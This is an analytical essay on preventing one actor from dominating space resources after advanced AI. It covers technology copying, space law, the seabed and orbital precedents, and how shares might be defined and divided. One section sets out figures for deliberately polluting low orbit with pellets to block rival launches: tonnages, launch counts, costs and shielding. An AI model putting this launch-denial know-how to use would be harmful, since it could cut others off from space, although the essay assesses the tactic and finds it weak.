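Late starters can copy existing technology instead of inventing it again. Forethought considers this the most convincing objection to its growth argument, and the one whose outcome it is least sure of. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. Forethought says the same happens in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model, and, according to Forethought, OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance.

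To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. It would also have to keep foreign factories from learning to make the new machines, even though most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, where each generation of robots would then build the next. Much of the technology would probably spread unless a small group seized power or a bloc of allies made a determined effort to prevent it.

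Critics answer that copying happens at human speed. If the leader's research runs at 100 times the normal pace, a foreign team that takes a year to understand a new robot will have copied a machine that is a century of normal progress out of date. Forethought replies that the foreign team would also have AI, which should speed up copying as much as invention. Much then depends on how far behind the rivals' AI is, and on whether building physical industry takes months or years. A six-month gap in AI could be decisive if the leader's robots double in number every month, but would matter much less if they double every year.

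Copying would be harder once the industry was in space. The German factories matter because the leader needs them, but a self-replicating industry that made nearly everything itself would need no foreign workers, and rivals could not buy one of its machines and take it apart. Before launch, while the designers and prototypes were still on Earth, they would have to learn how the technology works.

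### Blocking the way out

An actor with a small lead in space might try to extend it by preventing others from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether filling low orbits with debris could do this. A departing rocket crosses the most crowded region, between 250 and 1,250 kilometres up, in about 500 seconds. Forethought calculates the expected number of fatal collisions by multiplying the density of dangerous debris by the rocket's cross-section, its speed relative to the debris and the crossing time. At present debris levels, this gives about 5 × 10^-7 per launch, or one rocket lost in every two million launches.

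Collisions in orbit create fragments that can cause more collisions. In a runaway case, known as Kessler syndrome, debris would accumulate faster than it fell back to Earth. Forethought considers a very pessimistic case in which launches become 500,000 times as dangerous as they are now. Each rocket would then suffer an average of 0.25 fatal collisions, so about 78% of launches would get through and each success would cost about 28% more. People could still leave Earth, though operators would lose a great many satellites.

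Deliberate pollution could be much worse. Someone could release sand or metal pellets about a millimetre wide, which are too small to track but large enough to wreck an unprotected rocket. With ten expected collisions per launch, an actor would need about 15,000 attempts for an even chance of getting one rocket through. With 100, they would need about 2 × 10^43.

Forethought estimates that these two levels would need about 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes of debris. This appears to be a mistake, because its own formula gives 5.8 × 10^8 kilograms for the higher level, which is 580,000 tonnes, not 58,000. Blocking launches would therefore take about ten times as much debris as the published figures suggest. Reaching the lower level would take roughly 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship, at 150 tonnes each, instead of the 40 Forethought gives. At $1,000 a kilogram, it would cost nearly $60 billion.

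Rockets could also carry shields. A thin outer sheet shatters a fast fragment, and the wall behind it absorbs the spray. Forethought estimates that, with a 20-centimetre gap between the sheet and the wall, an aluminium wall 0.66 centimetres thick would stop a fragment a centimetre across. Rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If the shield stopped 99% of the fragments that would otherwise be fatal, an average of ten fatal collisions per launch would fall to 0.1, and about nine launches in ten would succeed. Shielding is less promising if someone can design pellets that pass through the outer sheet intact. The wall would then have to be 4.6 centimetres thick, which would add about 75 tonnes to a Falcon 9 that weighs about 30 tonnes without fuel.

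The plan also makes little strategic sense. The leader would have to send self-sufficient machines into space and then launch sand hundreds of times in full view of other countries. Those countries could attack its launch sites or rush to send out their own machines before the debris blocked the way. A leader strong enough to prevent both would have little need for the debris. Sending moon rock instead would not help much, because it would have to slow down to settle into low Earth orbit. Slowing it through repeated passes through the upper atmosphere could take three to six months, and most loose grains would still miss the right orbit.

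*Could space debris block access to outer space*, a shorter account of the same research, concludes that deliberate debris matters much less than it first seemed. It also suggests that other ways to block launches could work much better. A reader proposes a network of armed satellites that would shoot rockets while they are climbing against Earth's gravity and are easy to damage. Forethought has not assessed weapons of this kind, so its result makes debris unlikely to work but does not rule out a blockade by other means. The leader also does not need a blockade if it can grow faster than everyone else.

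### From resources to control

Rivals that cannot catch up might use force. The growth essay leaves this out, but it matters a lot in the early years, when the leader's industry is small and depends on a few launch sites. If the number of machines doubles every eight months, those years could last almost two decades, giving other governments plenty of time to threaten the leader or bargain with it. If the number doubles every month, they would have less than two and a half years.

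Even an actor with almost all the resources might not be able to give orders to everyone else. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either of them, largely because both have nuclear weapons. A much richer leader might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and its factories in space would be out of those weapons' reach. But as long as its own people and government remained on Earth, a nuclear attack could still do it great harm. Deterrence could therefore preserve a rival's independence for a long time, but it would not preserve the rival's share of resources, which a cap is meant to protect.

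More energy would also not guarantee dominance, since the owner of a Dyson swarm might still lose to an actor on Earth with a far more capable AI. But a mature swarm would give its owner power over everyone further from the Sun, because collectors in a close orbit shade those behind them. Competitors might therefore keep moving inward until their equipment overheated, and the owner of the most heat-resistant design could win. Shading hardly matters at first, because evenly spread collectors that catch 0.1% of the sunlight take only 0.1% from everyone further out. At 50% they would take half, including half of Earth's sunlight unless the owner left a gap.

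### Whether Earth would decide it first

The contest might be decided before anyone builds much in space. One researcher guesses that there is about a 70% chance that competition on Earth settles the long-term future, about a 30% chance that competition for the Sun's energy does, and almost no chance that later struggles over the galaxy do. These estimates do not come from a model.

The lead-time model suggests that a lead could become dominance on Earth as well as in space. Human energy use could double about 13 times before it matched all the sunlight that reaches the planet. If industry on Earth doubled every month, a one-year lead would cover 12 of those doublings, and the leader could dominate without going to space. If industry doubled every two years, a one-year lead would matter little on Earth or in space. Space adds a separate danger mainly when something limits growth on Earth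 but not beyond it. Borders and property rights could do this, since a country cannot cover its neighbours' deserts with solar panels without their consent.

Forethought imagines an AI company with $1 trillion of factories and equipment and nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its equipment every month, reaching $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion. Forethought later raised its estimate of the company's chances, because AI that had already improved its own software might design faster-growing machines, but still considers the company unlikely to overtake the rest of the world.

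In space, the company would have to outgrow only what its rivals could launch, because almost none of the $400 trillion of existing capital is there. Its quarter of one per cent of the world's productive capital would put it far below any cap on Earth, but it might still be the first to exceed a cap in space.

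## What space law permits and where law has limited shares before

Space law would not stop a company from taking more than a quarter of the energy or material in use beyond Earth, as long as its home government licensed the work. The treaties prevent countries from owning places in space but set no limit on how much anyone may remove from them. Governments have agreed on specific numbers to limit or reserve shares of two other commons, the deep seabed and the orbit that television satellites use.

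### A ban on owning places

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of space law. More than 115 states belong to it, including the United States, China and Russia. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space, provided it does so for the benefit of all countries (United Nations 2002). Article II bars "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means.

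Article VI leaves little room for a private buyer to own a piece of the Moon, though people have sometimes argued that one could because Article II mentions only national appropriation. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, as it is for its own agencies, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. A private title would also need a government to recognise it, and a government that granted somebody a lunar crater would be exercising the kind of authority that Article II rules out.

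None of this limits extraction. On the high seas, no country owns the water, but a trawler's crew owns the fish it catches. If the same rule applies in space, a company could remove every tonne of ice from a lunar crater without claiming the crater. The treaty doesn't mention mining, so states disagree about whether the rule applies. The Space Review's *Space mining* describes the main positions. The United States considers mining lawful as long as no state exercises sovereignty over the site, and accepts that miners own their equipment but not the ground beneath it. Norway and Austria start from the duty to benefit all countries and would look to the rules for the deep seabed. Belgium wants a guarantee that all states share fairly in the profits, which would still allow one company to do all the mining.

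### Who owns the ore

The Moon Agreement, a 1979 treaty, makes the natural resources of the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system "the common heritage of mankind". Under Article 11, no state, company or person can own the surface, what lies beneath it, or resources "in place". The phrase "in place" leaves open who owns ore once it has been mined. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime to govern it. One purpose of that regime is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

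Article 6 of the Moon Agreement comes closest to limiting quantity. It lets states on scientific missions use as much lunar material as they need to support those missions. The agreement also calls for an international regime to govern mining, but states have not created one. The agreement has only 17 parties, none of them a leading space power, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024.

The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed their own space mining laws. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows Americans to own, use and sell the space resources they extract, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg's 2017 law provides that space resources can be owned. It applies to companies with a registered office in Luxembourg,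 whatever their shareholders' nationality, and requires them to get a minister's written authorisation for each mission.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, are non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and they may set up "safety zones" around their sites to prevent harmful interference. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, ask who will decide how large these zones are and whether anyone will guard them. Several countries want the same few polar sites, where they expect to find ice, and a large enough zone could keep rivals away from a deposit almost as well as ownership would.

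The Accords have spread quickly. NASA (2026) counted 76 signatories in late September, and Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October, according to VietnamPlus' *US welcomes Vietnam’s accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration* (2026). China and Russia have not signed and are promoting a rival framework, the International Lunar Research Station.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Who owns extracted material | Limit on one actor's share |
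|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | More than 115 states | Disputed | None |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 17 states | Left to a future international regime | None, though states must share benefits |
| US law, 2015 | American citizens and companies | Whoever extracts it | None |
| Luxembourg's law, 2017 | Companies with a registered office there | The licensed company | None |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | Nobody legally; 78 states have signed | Left mostly to national law | None |

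A United Nations working group is trying to bring these positions together. Nine European states proposed it in 2021 as a multilateral answer to the national laws. Its mandate, given in *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), is to write recommended principles that every member of the UN's space committee can accept. The General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution. The mandate lists benefit-sharing as a possible subject for later work but does not mention limits on anyone's share.

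Progress on the central dispute has been slow. The advocacy group NSS (2025) reported that some states still argued at the full committee's 2025 session that national mining laws violate Article II. By that October, members had not reached a common understanding on four proposed principles, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). One would adopt the Accords' position that extraction is not inherently appropriation.

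At a meeting in April 2026, the group's chair, Steven Freeland, promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, with the aim of reaching consensus by 2027 (United Nations, *Outer Space*, machine transcript). Even if the group succeeds, its principles will be recommendations. Because it works by consensus, any country that hopes to lead in space can keep a cap out of the principles.

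### One company and one asteroid

Suppose a company in Luxembourg obtains its authorisation and mines an asteroid about 1.3 kilometres across. It turns half the mass into solar collectors that weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. The collectors cover about 280,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Italy. At Earth's distance from the Sun, they catch a trillionth of its output, about 19 times the energy people use today. If nobody else has built anything similar, the company holds nearly all the solar power in use in space and about 95% of the energy in use anywhere.

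It is hard to find a rule that the company has broken. It has claimed no territory, so the best case against it rests on Article II's ban on appropriation "by means of use". A company that grinds up a whole asteroid has appropriated it in a fairly plain sense. But the treaty does not define a celestial body, and the company could avoid the argument by leaving a remnant behind or taking a little from each of fifty asteroids. Even if a court accepted the argument, the resulting rule would limit only how much of one asteroid a company may consume, not its share of the solar system.

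Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to have "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult beforehand if their plans might cause harmful interference. Collectors that catch a trillionth of the sunlight leave everyone else's supply practically unchanged. If they did interfere, Luxembourg would have to consult, but the treaty gives nobody the power to order it to stop.

Article VIII protects the company's ownership of objects it launches into space or builds on a celestial body. The article fits self-replicating machines less well. A collector that robots assemble in open space from asteroid metal was never launched from Earth and does not stand on a celestial body, so its legal status is uncertain. Article VI would still make Luxembourg responsible for the collector, because that article covers all of a country's activities in space.

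Outsiders would also have trouble checking what the company held. Article XII opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other states on a reciprocal basis, but it doesn't cover collectors orbiting the Sun.

Luxembourg has the most power here, because it could write a ceiling into the company's licence or refuse to renew the licence. But that would mean restraining a major taxpayer, and the company could try to move its next project to a more permissive country. Competition law is another possibility, but it can be slow. The Space Review reports that Standard Oil controlled 90% of American oil production in 1882 and was broken up only in 1911, although Congress had passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890. A space industry that doubled every eight months would double about 31 times in those 21 years. American antitrust law also targets abusing a monopoly or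 gaining one unfairly, so a company that grew large just by being first might not break it.

States could add a cap to the Outer Space Treaty, but an amendment binds only those that accept it. Any party can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. A country whose company was far ahead could leave legally and lose very little by waiting, because the company's industry could keep doubling during that year.

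### A limit on shares of the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) contains a rule much closer to a power cap. It applies to the mining of polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt on the deep ocean floor beyond any country's waters. To mine them, a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a member state.

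Annex III, Article 6 sets two limits on the nodule sites that any one state may hold or sponsor:

- Within a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the centre of the proposed site, the state's existing sites and the new one together may not cover more than 30%, or 120,000 square kilometres.
- Over the whole international seabed, a state that already has 2% of the area open to mining may not add to it.

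Both limits exclude sites that the Authority has reserved. The Authority adds together everything a country sponsors, so the country can't get around the limits by splitting its claim among several companies. If several states sponsor a consortium, the Authority divides the consortium's area among them in proportion. It can approve a site that exceeds either limit if it finds that no state would gain a monopoly or shut others out.

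The convention also reserves shares. An applicant must propose an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts that it estimates are equal in value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the applicant can mine only the other. Since the applicant does not know which part it will get, it has a reason to divide the area fairly.

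The United States and other industrial countries objected to much of this system, and a 1994 agreement weakened it. The agreement ended production ceilings and the duty to transfer technology. It also lets the original applicant apply for a reserved part that the Enterprise fails to use within 15 years, as long as the applicant offers the Enterprise a joint venture. But the agreement strengthened the Authority in one way. When its technical commission recommends a site, its council can now reject the site by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the council's main groups of states. The convention had required a consensus to reject one. The agreement left both area limits in force.

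The local limit is much stricter than the 2% limit. A mining site usually covers up to 75,000 square kilometres, so a state with one full-sized site could not normally add another next to it, because the two would cover 150,000 and exceed the local limit. The international seabed covers nearly 200 million square kilometres, so the 2% limit allows almost 4 million, enough for about 50 full-sized sites. That area is not much smaller than the Clarion–Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific with the most sought-after nodules. Without the local limit, one state could take most of the zone and still comply with the 2% limit. A cap on shares of all the matter in the solar system would be similarly loose, because most of that matter is in places where nobody could mine for a long time.

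The limits have never been tested on a working mine, because the Authority had issued only exploration contracts by the end of 2025. They also do not bind countries outside the convention. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining the international seabed.

### Guaranteed positions in orbit

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles Earth once a day and so appears to stay still in the sky. This geostationary orbit is a single ring, and satellites too close together on the same frequency interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates its use. For most frequencies, the ITU gives priority to whoever files first, but a country loses its claim if it has no satellite operating within seven years.

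Countries without satellites feared that geostationary orbit would be full before they could use it. In 1976, eight equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above them, but other states rejected the claim. The ITU eventually responded by setting part of the orbit aside. A plan it adopted in 1988 gives every member state at least one orbital position, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, for communications within its own territory. A separate plan for television, revised in 2000, gives each country in Europe, Africa and the Middle East the equivalent of ten analogue channels, and each country in Asia and the Pacific the equivalent of twelve. A country keeps these rights even if it launches nothing for decades.

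The orbital plans guarantee every country a minimum but set no maximum, so a rich country can hold dozens of other positions. Guarantees limit the largest holder only when they add up to most of the resource. If each of n states is guaranteed a fraction f, no state can hold more than 1 − (n − 1)f. With 194 states, a guarantee of 0.1% each would still let one state take about 81%. Keeping every state below 25% would require a guarantee of about 0.39% each, and about three-quarters of the resource would then belong to the other 193 states, including many that could not use it soon.

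In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier discusses James Schwartz's proposal to give each state transferable rights to mine in space, on the model of the ITU. Ternier acknowledges that this would be a clear mechanism but prefers an approach closer to seabed regulation, since national rights could strengthen national appropriation of something that belongs to all humanity. Transferability is also a problem for a cap, because one buyer could collect all the rights unless a separate rule stopped it.

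### Who controls launches

Launching is already far more concentrated than any cap would allow. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that SpaceX's share of the mass launched to orbit worldwide rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025. Its share among American launchers was 94%, and state-owned CASC had 93% of the Chinese market.

They trace this to reusable rockets, which pay off only if they fly often. SpaceX created its own demand by building Starlink, its satellite internet network, which accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025. Flying more often lowered costs and built experience, and Starlink's profits paid for further development. If Starlink flights carried average loads, SpaceX also launched slightly more than half of everything else that went to orbit, so it would exceed a 25% cap with or without Starlink.

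A large share of launches does not by itself give a company a large share of space resources. Metzger and colleagues' plan needs so little cargo from Earth that a modest number of heavy rockets could carry it. Once the plan's machines could make nearly everything themselves, launches would matter much less. The risk comes before then, when a dominant launch company could delay its rivals' cargo. If the machines doubled every month, a delay of about two weeks could put the leader over a 25% cap.

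Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the East India companies, which European governments chartered to trade in Asia. England first chartered its company in 1600, and the company eventually made treaties, governed territory and waged war. The government had little incentive to restrain it, since any restraint might help the Dutch or the French. When Parliament discussed taking control of the company in the 1690s, nearly a quarter of members owned its stock, and they voted against the change. Parliament did not end the company's monopoly on trade with India until 1813, and the British government took over its territories in 1858.

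The comparison explains well why governments protect a powerful company, but it is weaker evidence that the company will stay dominant. Each of the great trading companies eventually lost its lead, and the Dutch company was practically bankrupt when the state took it over in 1795. The English company became a territorial power by conquering and taxing people, and space has no inhabitants. Marcuzzi and Terzi accept this difference but argue that monopoly, unclear law and rivalry between states can give a company power without a population to conquer or tax.

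They do not recommend a cap. They think no government in a race with a rival will weaken its own leading company for long, so they look for ways the government could depend on it less. The American government could attach conditions to its contracts with SpaceX, appoint a director to the company's board, buy a minority stake in it, or keep a second launch company in business. The countries in the Artemis Accords could also jointly pay for an alternative launcher.

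If they are right, a cap that the United States imposed on its own companies would not last. A cap that also bound China would be easier to defend in Washington, because China could not use American restraint to get ahead. A shared cap would work only if each country could check what the other was doing.

### Rules that would start later

Will MacAskill describes several possible restrictions in an essay for Forethought. Countries could sign a treaty that limits the quantity of space resources anyone can own or use, or that requires international approval before anyone claims them. They could also make a non-binding agreement like the Artemis Accords, or encourage a norm. The United States could set a precedent through its own decisions. Any of these could apply to the number of objects in orbit, to resources elsewhere in the solar system, or to resources beyond it. They could also include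 a condition on leaving the solar system.

Weaker rules are much easier to agree on. The Artemis Accords gained 78 signatories in six years, while the Moon Agreement has 17 parties after more than four decades. But the Accords mostly require little sacrifice, and a cap would require the leading country to give up a great deal. That country seems unlikely to obey a non-binding cap once it is about to exceed the limit.

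MacAskill also suggests that lawyers and diplomats promote a reading of the Outer Space Treaty under which "seizers keepers" grabs of resources are clearly illegal. This would avoid the need for a new treaty, but the United States has defended a permissive reading for decades. States might do better to address the narrower, still unsettled question of which private uses of space resources violate the treaty, by adopting rules for small projects that would also make sense for enormous ones. A rule that a miner may keep whatever it digs up, for example, seems harmless for a few tonnes of lunar ice but would let one company keep an entire asteroid belt.

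A limit could also apply only after some trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might agree to this more readily because it would not restrict them today. But if the trigger were an intelligence explosion, somebody would have to declare that one had begun, and the leading company or country would have the least reason to share its evidence, which would be the best available.

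The 1% trigger is easier to measure but may leave little time. If Earth's economy stayed the same size, a space economy that doubled every month would grow from 1% of it to 100% in less than seven months, and one that doubled every eight months would take about four and a half years. Governments would therefore have to settle the rule's details and build inspection systems before the trigger is reached.

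When the limit takes effect also depends on what counts as the space economy. Marcuzzi and Terzi cite a figure that already exceeds $600 billion a year, about 0.5% of world output. Almost all of that comes from activities such as satellite services, so internet subscriptions could trigger the limit before anyone had mined an asteroid. A more useful trigger would count only industry that runs on material from space, which is close to zero today.

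## Defining and dividing shares of space resources

Definitions matter even more for the cap than for the trigger that would start it. Drafters must choose a unit, such as energy or mass, and a total to compare holdings with before anyone can tell whether an actor is over the limit.

### Choosing a unit

An actor's share can depend heavily on whether it is measured by mass or by energy. Suppose one actor takes possession of Jupiter and leaves it idle, while another takes Mercury apart and uses half of it to build Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, which catches practically all the Sun's light.

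| What the cap measures | Share of Jupiter's owner | Share of the swarm's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Captured energy | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| Mass of the planets | 71% | 0.01% |
| Mass of the planets and the Sun | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Volume of space inside Neptune's orbit | Almost 0% | 0.0002% |
| Mass launched from Earth | Almost 0% | Possibly almost 0% |

(The volume figure assumes that the swarm's owner controls everything inside Mercury's orbit.)

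Capping each actor's share of mass would be a poor way to limit its power. The Sun makes up 99.8% of the solar system's mass, according to the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online essay about how a contest for space might unfold. If the total includes the Sun, one actor could own every planet and stay far below the cap. If the total excludes the Sun, Jupiter's owner would exceed the cap, while Mercury's owner could take all the sunlight and still comply.

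Captured energy comes closest to what a cap is meant to limit, provided that inspectors measure the energy itself and not the area of the collectors. Suppose two companies each own a million square kilometres of collectors, one at Mercury's distance from the Sun and the other at Jupiter's. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so the inner company catches about 180 times as much. A cap based on area would give each company a half share, even though the inner one has 99.4% of their combined power.

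Even equal amounts of power may not be equally useful. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can in principle do more with each joule. A flat black panel facing the Sun settles at about 530 kelvin at Mercury's distance and 145 kelvin at Jupiter's. If both companies ran computers at this theoretical limit, the company at Mercury's distance could do about 50 times as much computing as the other, instead of 180 times. Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum, so a treaty could ignore this correction for a long time.

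A cap on captured energy would not limit an actor who owned Jupiter but left its hydrogen unused. This gap is serious because fusing all of that hydrogen would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 70 million years. A treaty could cancel unused claims, as the ITU does with orbital positions after seven years. But owners would then have a reason to burn fuel early, even if it would be worth more in the distant future. Forethought describes a similar danger if settlers may keep whatever they grab. They might waste the energy of whole stars on launching more and faster probes, though Forethought is unsure how large this waste would be. A second limit, on the share of fuel and sites that one actor may close to others, would also apply to Jupiter's owner without encouraging anyone to burn hydrogen.

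A limit on regions of space would also cover an idle planet, but equal regions are hard to draw inside the solar system. The space within Mercury's orbit is a tiny part of the solar system, yet a swarm of solar collectors there could block everyone else's sunlight. Negotiators could divide the solar system into equal cones with their tips at the Sun, so that each cone received the same amount of sunlight, but anything in orbit would pass through many cones. A collector could stay in one cone only if the pressure of sunlight held it up against the Sun's gravity, so it could weigh no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh about 2,500 times as much per square metre.

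Regions work better between the stars, where neighbours are light-years apart. But giving each owner one star would not divide resources equally. Sirius A gives off about 15,000 times as much power as Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Their lifetime energy outputs differ only a few-fold, because Proxima will burn for trillions of years and Sirius A for about one billion. Owners who cared about the next million years would want Sirius A, while very patient ones might be nearly as happy with Proxima.

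Launch capacity is the easiest of these quantities to measure today, since rockets leave from a small number of known sites. SpaceX already exceeds any likely cap on it, and Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) reports that the company marked its stock market debut in June with plans for 100,000 satellites. But an industry that copies itself needs little cargo from Earth, so a permanent cap would need to be based on another quantity. Governments could still use launch figures as a warning that such an industry was about to begin.

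### Choosing a total

The simplest way to define an actor's share is as a fraction of all space resources in use. Under a 25% cap, an actor could hold at most a third as much as everyone else combined (0.25/0.75). If the others stopped growing, an actor at the limit would have to stop too, so slower countries could block the fastest one's growth. The leader would also benefit from helping the others grow, because it could add one unit for every three they added. This incentive is an advantage of the cap, but a leader might instead try to get around the limit by creating rivals that exist only on paper.

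A total that covers the whole solar system is more stable, because the Sun's output hardly changes. But a cap based on that total restrains nobody early on, as in the earlier example of an actor with a millionth of the Sun's output.

This problem is far worse for the reachable universe, the region that a probe leaving now could reach. By one estimate, it contains as much ordinary matter as 20 billion Milky Ways. Armstrong and Sandberg's highest count is 4.1 billion galaxies. If the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, the first estimate implies that the owner of the entire solar system holds less than one part in 10^21 of the total. A 25% cap would allow one actor to own the equivalent of five billion Milky Ways, including our own galaxy.

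Forethought treats a grab for resources within the solar system as a danger in its own right, and a cap should address it separately. While industry is small, the cap could limit each actor's share of the energy in use, with one limit for the solar system and another for resources beyond it. An enforcer in a distant galaxy would still need a way to turn an actor's overall share into a local rule.

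### A cap is not equality

Under a 10% cap, ten people could own everything, leaving nothing for the other eight billion. If six of the ten acted together, they would control 60%. A cap would produce equality by itself only if it equaled one person's fair share, about one part in eight billion. A cap a million times looser, at 0.0125%, would still guarantee at least 8,000 holders.

A guaranteed minimum helps the poorest people more than a cap does. With 20 billion galaxies, negotiators could give one to each of eight billion people and use only 40% of the total. But without a cap, a single actor could take the other 60%. Preventing both poverty and domination therefore requires a minimum and a cap.

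### Equal claims for everyone alive

In 1986, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed an "Inheritance Day" on which every living person would receive an equal, permanent and transferable share of all unowned resources in space. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revive the idea in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* as a response to AGI. They expect human skills to lose nearly all their economic value just as rapid growth makes capital extremely profitable. They want to give everyone some capital before that happens, because people without any would have nothing left to trade.

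The plan takes nothing from existing owners, so it should be easier to accept than redistribution. It would also avoid the waste of homesteading, the old practice of giving land to whoever occupies and develops it. Homesteaders spend effort racing each other that they could have spent using the land. Because the distribution happens only once, nobody can get a larger share by having more children, and parents would provide for their children out of their own share.

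Peterson and colleagues are not very worried about how resources are first divided, because of an economic result called the Coase theorem. If ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will lead to an efficient use of resources no matter who owned them at first. "Efficient" means only that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. An outcome in which one person owns the entire universe could be efficient, so the theorem is no reason for supporters of a cap to be reassured.

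Nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be. One person may want a single nearby star and another a thousand distant ones. Two people can solve this if one divides and the other chooses. The seabed convention uses this method to get applicants to propose two equal sites. In 2016, the computer scientists Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published a method for any number of people that leaves nobody preferring someone else's share, but even for a small group, the proven upper limit on the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

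A shared fund would be more practical than eight billion separate parcels. Peterson and colleagues point to Poland, which put many state companies into competing investment funds after communism and gave vouchers for them to 27 million people. Each voucher represented the same mixture of assets, so nobody had to compare one factory with another. The weakness is that fund managers would control the claims, so a manager who ran 30% of them would exceed a 25% cap on control without owning any.

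### Division among states

Governments would negotiate any treaty, so they might divide space among themselves first. Dividing it equally among 194 states would give each about 0.5%. A citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would have a claim more than 100,000 times as large as an Indian citizen's. Dividing space by population would treat individuals equally and keep every state under a 25% cap, since India and China each have less than a fifth of the world's people. Dividing it by economic output at market exchange rates would put the United States over that cap from the start.

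In practice, whoever governs a state controls its share. One critic of Plan A fears that an agreement giving China a share proportional to its population could put as many as 10^52 future people under a dictator. A 25% cap would allow that share, which would be only about 17%.

Defenders of the plan reply that it would forbid slavery and torture everywhere, and perhaps guarantee people a right to leave. They also expect dogmatic colonies to change their beliefs within a few thousand years. Critics consider the bans too vague and far too weak. They also doubt that beliefs would change if a ruler could order an AI to keep a colony committed to one ideology. Giving claims directly to citizens would help only if their government could not tax the claims away or force people to sign them over.

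### Bargaining power and auctions

Dividing space resources by bargaining power would give each party about what it could expect to win in a conflict, so none would have much reason to start one. Powerful countries would probably accept this more readily than equal shares. One objection, which *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* reports from the AI Futures Project's space supplement to *AI 2040*, is that people who expect such a division will spend the intelligence explosion trying to strengthen their position instead of cooperating to reduce its risks.

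According to the reply, *AI 2040* creates the same incentive by letting people convert wealth into galaxies. People who believed that their wealth when AGI arrives would permanently determine their position might take reckless bets or resist safety measures that could delay their profits. Negotiators could weaken this incentive by basing shares on existing figures that nobody can change, such as last year's population.

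Governments could also auction space resources, an option *Introducing Plan A* mentions for galaxies. They would not have to guess what a galaxy is worth, and they could share the proceeds among everybody. However, bidders would use money they already had, so the result would largely reflect existing wealth. Organisers could avoid this by giving everyone the same number of tokens to bid with, which would make the auction a way to carry out an equal division.

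### Releasing resources slowly

Peterson and colleagues would give people some of their inheritance immediately and keep most of it in trust, as wealthy parents do for young children, because nobody has experience managing resources in space. The AI 2040 supplement suggests something similar for the world as a whole. People would divide a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after 100 years, another after 1,000 years, and the rest in later instalments of the same size. If each later date were ten times as far away as the one before, the last tenth would become available in ten billion years.

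Releasing claims to space resources slowly gives later generations a say and time to correct mistakes. Buyers could defeat this by buying claims before they are released, so the treaty would need to ban such sales.

Delay also loses resources, because cosmic expansion constantly carries galaxies out of reach. The reachable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by roughly one light-year a year, so its volume falls by about one part in 5.5 billion annually. With 20 billion galaxies, about four are lost each year. Waiting a thousand years would lose fewer than 4,000 of them, or 0.00002% of the total, which seems a small loss for a better decision. Peterson and colleagues quote a much higher figure from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, who said in 2017 that humanity was losing 50 galaxies a second to its political quarrels. That cannot be right, because at that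 rate even 100 billion galaxies would be gone in about 63 years.

The reply to *AI 2040* proposes releasing resources by distance. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and later competitions or civic processes would assign each further shell, also 1,000 light-years thick. The first sphere contains very roughly ten million stars, at most about a ten-thousandth of those in the Milky Way, so an early mistake would affect only a tiny part of what exists. A probe needs at least 1,000 years to cross a shell, so holding one round every millennium would hardly slow anyone down.

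Winners of early rounds could use their gains to win later ones. The reply acknowledges that the rules would have to adjust for people who had enhanced themselves with resources they already held, but considers this solvable because each round is a chance to fix problems with the last. That holds only while earlier winners are too weak to block the fixes, so a cap would matter most in the first few rounds.

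### Resources for common purposes

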